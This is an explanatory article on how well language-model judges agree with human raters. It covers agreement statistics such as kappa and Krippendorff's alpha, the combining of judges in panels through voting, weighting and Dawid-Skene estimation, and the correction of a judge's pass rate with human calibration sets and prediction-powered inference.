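# When language-model judges agree with human raters on bounded tasks: panels of different models and human-rated calibration sets

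## What a judge model does and how its agreement with people is measured

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs, usually from other language models. Researchers and developers use judges because human grading of free text is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an output shares with a reference answer, often miss correct answers that are worded differently. A judge's grades are useful only to the extent that they match the grades suitable people would give the same outputs. On some tasks, judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but on others they agree much less.

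Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Several groups, including theirs, had already tried the idea. The study compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 on chatbot answers with about 3,000 expert votes and another 3,000 from the public, and found agreement above 80%.

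### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's prompt contains the output to be graded, instructions for grading, and usually the question or task that produced the output. The instructions can be a single line or a full rubric, which gives criteria and a scale and often describes what earns each score. The judge returns a score, a label or a preference, often with a short reason.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes the three usual set-ups as functions of a judge model J. In the first, J(a) is the score the judge gives a single output a, relying only on its instructions and what it learned in training about good and bad outputs. In the second, the judge also receives a reference answer r, which is a correct or exemplary answer, and the score is J(a, r). In the third, the judge compares two outputs, and J(a, b) is its preference between them,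 usually with a tie allowed.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) used a typical reference-based set-up in *Judge's Verdict*. The judge received a question, a system's answer and a reference answer, and scored the system's answer 0 for no alignment with the reference, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. A second prompt presented the material in a different order, and the final score was the average of the two prompts' scores, rescaled to 0 to 1.

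The order in which a judge model sees two answers can affect its verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times. Pairwise comparison also becomes harder to scale as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring outputs one at a time avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when someone changes the judge model.

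### Bounded and open tasks

A judging task is bounded when a fixed rubric, a short output or a reference answer limits the verdicts a careful grader could defend. The question-answering task of Verga and colleagues is a clear case. The grader sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer contains the meaning of the reference. If the reference is "4 July 1776" and the model's answer includes "July 4th, 1776", a careful grader would mark it correct.

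MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, includes open-ended tasks such as writing an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. Two readers can prefer different posts without either being wrong. Judges agree with people noticeably less on such tasks. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often changed the ranking of the models being evaluated.

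Many tasks lie in between. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark long, argumentative solutions to German law exam cases. They gave it an expert's reference solution and a rubric of ten dimensions adding up to 100 points, so the task is still bounded despite the length of the solutions.

A reference answer can also keep a judge from being misled by the answer it is grading. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers it was grading.

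### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping its own overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

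Suppose a judge and a human each grade 100 answers. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and split on the remaining 10, five each way. Raw agreement is 90%. Each passes 90% of the answers, so by chance they would both pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the batch is instead half good and half bad, with 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails and the same 10 splits, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

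| | Mostly good answers | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Split | 10 (5 each way) | 10 (5 each way) |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on passes | 94% | 90% |
| Agreement on fails | 50% | 90% |

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends the measure in the last two rows for cases where one label is rare. In the mostly good batch, the two raters give 20 fail verdicts between them, and only 10 of those match the other rater's verdict. So the low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge, which is unreliable at spotting bad answers even though the 85 easy passes hide this.

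The same thing happens with real ratings. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs before breeding and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Nearly every eye passed, and kappa was only 0.18. Rearranging the 53 agreements into an even mix of passes and fails raised kappa to 0.77.

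The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large for judge models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that on MT-Bench raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, so "85% agreement" corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. On RewardBench, another benchmark, the gap averaged 10 points. Chance agreement rises when one label dominates, as the table shows, so the formula contradicts the paper's claim that balanced labels cause the gap.

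When almost every item gets the same label, a handful of items can change kappa widely, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures. The usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't help much either. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and their kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" on one published scale and "poor" on two others.

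### Ordered scales and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa fixes this for ordered scales by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

κw = 1 − Σ(i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the judge scored i and the human scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

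The choice of weights can change kappa substantially. *ASCENT* (2026), a benchmark of diagnostic reasoning, compared two judges on 313 items. The same pairs of verdicts gave a kappa of 0.62 without weights, 0.70 with weights proportional to the distance, and 0.78 with quadratic weights. It isn't clear that weights were appropriate, since the labels were "correct match", "overly specific", "overly broad" and "others", and an overly broad answer is not obviously further from correct than an overly specific one.

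Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings across all the items. The analyst has to choose a measure of distance that suits the scale. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* found that treating ordered ratings as unordered categories considerably understates their reliability. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses an ordinal distance for quality ratings, so that a one-point difference counts for less than a three-point one, and applies alpha both to judge–human agreement and to repeated runs of one judge. Alpha also allows for missing ratings, which helps when each person has graded only part of the set.

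### Correlation, and a judge that is always one point low

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r measures how close their relation is to a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

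A constant offset doesn't lower any of these coefficients. Suppose people score 100 answers, 25 at each score from 2 to 5, and a judge scores every answer exactly one point lower. Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau (in the version that allows for ties) all equal 1. The judge and the people never give the same score, so raw agreement is 0% and plain kappa is −0.23. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71 because it penalizes small differences less than large ones.

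Han and colleagues designed their test of judges around this problem. They had 54 models grade answers against references and kept the 36 whose scores correlated with the human average at 0.80 or better. They then checked kappa for those 36, and 27 passed.

### People as the yardstick

Researchers usually compare a judge's kappa with the kappa between human raters on the same items, because a value such as 0.6 means little on its own. A judge at 0.6 is doing about as well as a qualified grader if two such graders reach only 0.6 with each other, but badly if they reach 0.9. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares the judge's kappa with the range of ten pairwise kappas from five experts who rated the same items, rather than with a fixed threshold.

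Early results looked strong by this standard. Leaving out ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. But agreement between people varies a lot from task to task. In Han and colleagues' study, the three annotators, working from reference answers, reached an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. In the German law exams, when three reviewers independently graded the same solution, their highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

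The comparison has to be like with like, and often it isn't. Many studies compare the judge with the average or median of several people, and then compare that result with agreement between individuals. A median is steadier than any one person's score, so a judge can come out ahead of the human figure without being better than a single human rater. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines this practice and also measures agreement with the judge entered as one more rater, pair by pair. It guards against a related trap too. If a researcher picks out the contested items using the same ratings that later serve as the baseline, human–human agreement on those items is low by construction, and the judge looks good beside it. The paper uses one group of raters to select the items and another to set the baseline. (A formal procedure, the alternative annotator test, checks whether a judge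 could take the place of one of the human raters.)

The choice of human raters depends on the question. Trained lawyers should judge whether an exam solution applies the law correctly, and members of the public should judge which of two chatbots the public likes better. Zheng and colleagues collected votes from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, and from ordinary visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots.

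Sometimes only one person can answer the question being rated. In *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied short texts that tell a user why a system has recommended a film. One of their questions was whether the text was convincing to that user, so they treated the ratings of the 39 users themselves as the truth. They tested both outside annotators and the judges against those ratings. On other tasks, a reference answer can allow more people to act as raters. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant documents. Their agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.88, on a task that would otherwise have required legal expertise.

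### Ranking systems, estimating an average and deciding single items

The level of agreement a judge needs depends on what its grades are for. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for systems that make charts, checks its judge on single rubric items, whole-case scores and the final leaderboard, with a different statistic for each.

To rank systems, a judge needs to put their average scores in the right order. Being equally harsh on every system doesn't change the ranking, and random errors in the averages shrink as more items are graded. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between judge and human ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and agreement improved substantially when the ratings were averaged for each model.

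However, averaging does not correct a judge's bias toward particular systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges decided 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine systems. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for another two and 0.167 for the last. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, these values mean 2, 6 and 15 pairs were in the wrong order. Tau is a coarse measure with so few systems, and the rankings alone could not show whether a judge's errors were systematic or random.

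A judge model can estimate an average score or a pass rate accurately only if its errors cancel out. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of about 0.74, but the judge passed 62.1% of the answers and the people passed 72.0%. The judge failed an answer that people had passed in 10.8% of cases, and passed one that people had failed in only 0.9%. Its pass rate was therefore about ten points lower than the human one, and grading more answers would not close the gap. A judge that made more mistakes, but equally many in each direction, would give a better estimate.

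Decisions about single items are the most demanding use of a judge model, because errors cannot cancel out across items. The relevant measures are the typical size of an error and the judge's agreement with human raters at the threshold that triggers the decision.

The three measures can give very different results for the same judge, as they did for one in the study by Nagl and colleagues. When five other judges re-ranked the 12 systems, their rankings correlated with its own at 0.92 to 0.97, but this is agreement among judges and would not reveal a bias they all shared. Across the 45 solutions that people also graded, its average mark was within 0.01 points of theirs on the 100-point scale. On individual solutions, its marks differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, and its kappa on the pass/fail decision was 0.60. That is respectable next to human graders who differ by more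 than 20 points, but an error of that size could change the result for a student near the pass mark.

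## Why combining judges can help, and what limits the gain

In the German law exams, the judge's errors on single solutions largely cancelled out when its marks were averaged. Errors may also cancel when several judges mark the same solution, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest result on pooled judgement in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

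If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such judges the majority is right on 94.2% of items, and with nine it is right on 98.0%. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. For example, if three judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

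The theorem assumes that some fact makes one answer correct. On a bounded task, there usually is such a fact. On an open task, a researcher may have to define the correct verdict as the one most readers would give.

A panel can also do worse than its best judge when the judges differ in accuracy. Suppose three independent judges are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right (44.1%), when the best judge and exactly one other are right (37.8%), or when only the two weaker judges are right (4.9%). These add up to 86.8%, compared with 90% for the best judge alone.

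Independence is the hardest condition to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never communicate still make correlated errors if common causes, such as shared evidence, influence them all. Judge models on a panel normally grade without seeing each other's verdicts, but they typically work from the same prompt, rubric and reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, the judges that follow it will all be wrong.

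Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 20% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them all. Each judge is then 80% accurate overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, three judges deciding by majority vote reach 81.5%, nine reach 80.4%, and a very large panel falls back to 80%. Adding judges raises the panel's accuracy on the ordinary items but lowers it on the misleading ones. In general, the accuracy of a very large panel approaches the share of items on which a single judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

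A panel's accuracy depends on how difficulty varies between items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a formula in which each item's chance of a correct vote follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For judges that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.4 between their votes' correctness, it gives a panel accuracy of 82.5% for three judges and about 85% for an unlimited number. These gains are far smaller than those under Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes independent votes.

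### The error of an averaged score

The limit on pooling is simpler for numerical scores. We can write a judge's score on an item as t + b + e, where t is the score suitable people would give, b is a bias all the judges share, and e is the judge's remaining error on that item. Across items, e averages zero and has variance s², and its correlation between any two judges is r.

Averaging k judges leaves b unchanged and replaces e with the average of k such errors. The variance of their sum contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by k² gives

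[ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

and the mean squared error of the averaged score is therefore

MSE = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

With b = 0.3, s = 1 and r = 0.4, the parts are as follows.

| Judges | Shared bias, b² | Shared variation, rs² | Private variation, (1 − r)s²/k | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
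| 9 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Averaging more judges reduces only the private variation. Three judges remove two-thirds of it, and the next six remove less than a quarter of the original amount. If the judges' errors had been fully independent, averaging nine judges would have reduced the total to 0.20.

This is a special case of a decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996. *DICE* (2021), a paper on ensembles of neural networks, gives the general version, which replaces the single bias, variance and covariance with averages across members. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) derive the same kind of curve for judge panels, where the variance of the panel's average falls towards the average covariance between members as the panel grows.

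Judges can also have different constant biases, and these partly cancel. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) separates the bias of the combined prediction from the average bias of its members. Suppose three judges score 0.6, 0.3 and 0 points too high. Their squared biases average 0.15, but the bias of their average score is 0.3, which squares to 0.09. If their biases were 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the panel's bias would be zero.

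### Effective votes

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as k correlated ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to judge panels:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of k correlated judges has variance s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, and the average of n independent judges has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives Kish's formula. At r = 0.4, three judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent judges, and nine to 2.14. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

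Reducing the correlation between judges' errors therefore helps more than adding judges. Three judges with r = 0.1 provide 2.5 effective votes, as many as an unlimited panel with r = 0.4. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, had an average error correlation of 0.39 and provided about two effective votes.

The effective vote count assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs of judges, so Kohli also checks it by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't require that assumption. The count also leaves out the constant bias b, so a panel could have many effective votes and still rate every item half a point too high.

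A panel's effective size also depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. Li and colleagues describe an item for which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A judge that picks the second label and a judge that picks the third are both wrong when scored against the majority label, but they differ from human opinion in different ways. The panel's effective size can therefore differ between choosing the majority label and reproducing the spread of human labels.

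### What a mixed panel is meant to change

Verga and colleagues built their panel from three model families, partly because a single judge's biases affect every grade it gives. Combining models from different developers could make their errors less correlated, dilute each model's preference for its own output, and balance harsh judges against lenient ones.

Lower correlation is the most valuable of these and the least certain. Companies train their models on overlapping text and use similar architectures, and the judges on a panel usually get the same prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the same company tended to share more errors, but also that more accurate models shared more errors even across companies. A developer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get judges whose errors are less independent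 than expected. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

Some shared errors may come from the task instead of the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with a cheaper kind of judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places. It lists possible causes, including literal reading of the rubric, unwritten conventions, shared training and a reluctance to award top levels, but its data could not show which were responsible. If the cause is a missing convention, the rubric needs to be improved, because another judge given the same rubric will probably miss the convention too.

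Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, and it can extend to other models from the same family. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, cites both forms as a reason to try combining judges. Kim and colleagues show that some of this bias can arise without any preference for a familiar style. They used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, so a model that made the same mistake as the judge got credit for it. The judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

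Pooling dilutes a judge's bias toward outputs from its own model family. If one judge in three adds 0.6 points to those outputs, their average score from the panel rises by 0.2. But if three of the tested systems each have a judge from their own family on the panel and a fourth has none, the fourth is still at a disadvantage. Using judges from outside the tested families avoids this problem, as long as their errors aren't correlated with those of the tested models.

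The easiest difference to see between judges is severity. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges from different developers assessed the same assertions and passed 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of them. The benchmark uses a majority vote to reduce the effect of any single judge's strictness, but the combined result may still not match human ratings. The three pass rates average about 53%, which is almost exactly right if people would have passed 53%. But if people would have passed 70%, all three judges are too strict, and no average of their pass rates can reach 70%.

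### Means, medians and majorities

The mean weights all judges equally and treats every step on the scale as the same size. It is a good choice when the judges are about equally accurate, about equally correlated with one another, and use the scale in similar ways. But Ahn (2026) argues in *AGORA* that judges often differ in accuracy and in how they use the scale. A judge that spreads its scores from 1 to 5 will affect the ranking of items more than one that stays between 3 and 4, even if the second judge is more accurate.

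The median protects against a single erratic score because it ignores how far that score lies from the others. This protection is reliable only if most of the panel scores near the right value, and the median discards information when no score is erratic. With three judges whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the median's error variance is about a third larger than the mean's.

When an odd number of judges give pass/fail verdicts, the median is the majority verdict. Verga and colleagues used majority voting for these verdicts. They averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often did not reach a clear majority on that scale.

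Majority voting works best when judges are equally competent and independent, and when passing a bad output is as serious as failing a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem in which each voter must be right more than half the time in every relevant state of the world. Each judge therefore also needs a sensitivity (the share of truly good outputs it passes) and a specificity (the share of truly bad outputs it fails) that are both above one half, which high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

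### Veto by a minority

Many judges fail the second requirement. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judges on feedback about students' faulty Python programs. Most had sensitivity above 96%, but specificity was typically below 25%. They propose a minority veto, which rejects an output once a set number of judges, fewer than half, vote to fail it.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with five independent judges, each with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%.

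| Fail votes needed to reject | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone | 25% | 4% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 76% | 18% |

The majority vote catches fewer bad outputs than one judge alone, because each judge misses more than half of them. Requiring fewer votes to reject an output reverses this, but it also rejects more good outputs, and how many depends on how common bad outputs are. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 75 bad ones, rejecting on a single vote removes 57 bad outputs and 171 good ones, while requiring two votes removes 28 bad and 14 good.

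Choosing the threshold requires some outputs that people have already labelled, and Jain and colleagues used theirs to choose four votes out of 14. About 10% of their judges' verdicts were missing or unusable, and the voting rule affects how these count. A rule that requires ten pass votes treats each missing verdict as a vote to fail, while a rule that counts fail votes ignores it.

A veto suits lenient judges but can do harm with stricter ones. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel checking code rejected 7.5% of correct programs on ordinary items, but 33.7% on items where the vote was close. The share of incorrect programs it accepted rose less steeply, from 39.1% to 53.6%. Making rejection easier would catch some of those incorrect programs, but would also reject more correct ones.

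### Weights by reliability

If some judges are better than others, their votes should count for more. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982. It gives a voter with accuracy p the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

In the panel whose judges are 90%, 70% and 70% accurate, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote the best judge, and the panel's accuracy is 90% instead of the 86.8% from an unweighted majority. Adding two more judges at 70% raises accuracy to 91.7%, because the four weaker judges can now outvote the best one when they all disagree with it. An unweighted majority of the same five judges reaches only 89.0%.

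The proof assumes independent errors, known accuracies and two equally common answers. Only the last assumption is easy to relax. Accuracies are usually estimated from items with human labels, and small samples give unstable weights. For example, a judge that gets all ten test items right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

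Correlation between judges can do more damage than a poor estimate. Suppose the four 70% judges are copies of one model and always agree. Each still has the correct individual weight of 0.85, but their combined weight of 3.39 means they always outvote the 90% judge, so the panel's accuracy falls to 70%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a subtler three-judge case in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct error rates for each judge.

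### Estimating error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied medical records in which several observers report a fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their model estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together.

For pass/fail verdicts, the calculation can start by using the majority vote as each item's provisional label, then estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity against those labels. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the overall share of good items to give a new probability that each item is good, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The method needs at least three judges because two judges' votes supply only three independent frequencies, while the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each judge and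 the share of good items.

The model fits the votes equally well with the labels "good" and "bad" swapped throughout, so something outside the model must determine which label is which. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses agreement with the majority vote for this, which works only if the majority is usually right.

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that judges err independently given the true label, which is its main weakness when the judges are language models. Judges that make the same mistakes agree often, and the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It then gives them more weight and a dissenting judge less, even when the dissenter is right. On one of Kohli's datasets, the model did slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

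Longer scales also require more data. With K score levels, the model requires a K × K table for each judge, showing how often the judge gives each score at each true level. A five-point scale has 20 free entries per judge, and Ahn notes that a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each entry.

Ahn's alternative uses the order of the scale. Each item has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that a judge gives it a score of at least k is

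P(score ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The number α measures how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality, and the thresholds βₖ describe its severity. A lenient judge has low thresholds. On a five-point scale this takes five numbers per judge, and a judge that scores at random gets almost no weight. The estimates still cost some accuracy, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the number of items, so the plain mean can win on a small set with similar judges.

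This method, too, assumes that judges vote independently given an item's quality. Balasubramanian and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together. If the pattern of dependence is the same for good and bad outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence. If the pattern differs, the level of agreement also helps distinguish good outputs from bad ones. In their extreme case, every judge passes half the good outputs and half the bad ones, but the judges vote as a bloc only on the good ones. A single vote is then uninformative, but a rule that measures how united a large panel is can sort the outputs almost perfectly. The number of extra terms grows quickly with panel size, since nine judges make 36 pairs.

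None of these methods can find a bias that all the judges share, because they work only from the judges' own scores. If every judge rewards length, length becomes part of the estimated quality, and detecting that bias requires ratings from outside the panel.

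## How a small set of human ratings can correct a judge's average

Human ratings can reveal a bias that the judges share, even if people rate only some of the outputs. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses a few trusted labels to check the assumptions behind a correction for a judge's preferences about presentation. To correct a judge's average, people can rate a random subsample of the outputs it graded. The average difference between their grades and the judge's on that subsample estimates how far off the judge's average is. The same method works for a panel, because the calculation uses only the combined score.

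### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge gives pass/fail verdicts, its passes are a mixture of good outputs and bad outputs it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a calibration set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

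Suppose a lenient judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and passes 70% of outputs. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%. At that rate, about 545 of 1,000 outputs are good and 455 are bad. The judge passes about 518 of the good ones and 182 of the bad ones, for a total of 700, which matches the 70% pass rate.

The same judge would underrate a very good system. Once more than 88.9% of a system's outputs are good, the good ones the judge fails outnumber the bad ones it passes. The judge would give a system with a true rate of 98% a score of 93.9%.

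The correction applies only to the average and leaves every verdict unchanged. We can use it to estimate that about 182 of the 700 passed outputs are bad, but not to identify which ones. Fitting individual scores to human ones is a separate task. In the German law exams, the judge's average mark needed almost no correction, but its marks on single solutions were much less accurate.

### Why the correction can become unstable

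The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

For the lenient judge, J is 0.55. If the calibration set gave a specificity of 0.55 instead of 0.60, the corrected rate would be 50.0%, and if it gave 0.65, the rate would be 58.3%. A judge with the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 0.15 has a J of 0.10 and passes 90.5% of the same outputs. An estimate of 0.10 for that judge's specificity would give a corrected rate of 9.1%, and an estimate of 0.20 would give 69.7%. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested had a low J, below 0.25.

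A confidence interval for the corrected rate therefore has to reflect uncertainty in the calibration set as well as in the judged outputs. With θ for the true rate, p for the observed rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly bad and truly good outputs in the calibration set. Suppose the lenient judge grades 1,000 outputs and people rate a random 200 others, of which about 109 turn out good and 91 bad. The corrected rate then has a 95% margin of ±10.6 points. Uncertainty about specificity causes more than half of the variance.

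Rating more bad outputs than good ones would narrow the margin in this example, but only from ±10.4 points with an even split to ±10.0 with 130 bad outputs and 70 good ones. Lee and colleagues give a rule for choosing the split after a small pilot. Collecting a set number of bad outputs is hard, though, because nobody knows which outputs are bad until someone rates them. Picking them by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates that the calibration set is supposed to measure.

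The intervals work well when the assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs. Across 21 true pass rates, their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values. They also estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using human votes on a tenth of the comparisons. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

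The human ratings can also estimate the pass rate without any judge. In the worked example, the share of good outputs among the 200 rated ones has a margin of ±6.9 points, narrower than the corrected judge's ±10.6. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited supply of judged outputs, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to beat human ratings alone. A value of 85% is enough only if the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

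### Prediction-powered inference

The formula does poorly here because it uses the human ratings only to measure the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which a group led by Anastasios Angelopoulos introduced in 2023, uses them to measure the judge's bias directly:

estimate = judge's mean on all outputs + mean of (human − judge) on the rated outputs

In the legal benchmark *Beyond Case Law*, for example, the judge's pass rate was 9.9 percentage points below the human raters'. If the judge passed 65% of a much larger set of similar answers, the PPI estimate would be 65 + 9.9 = 74.9%. The method also works for marks out of 100 or ratings from 1 to 5, and it doesn't require knowing why the judge errs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that averages the judge's scores over only the outputs people did not rate.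 The two versions give nearly the same estimate when people rate a small random share of the outputs.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy. If N outputs have only a judge's score and n have a human rating too, the variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

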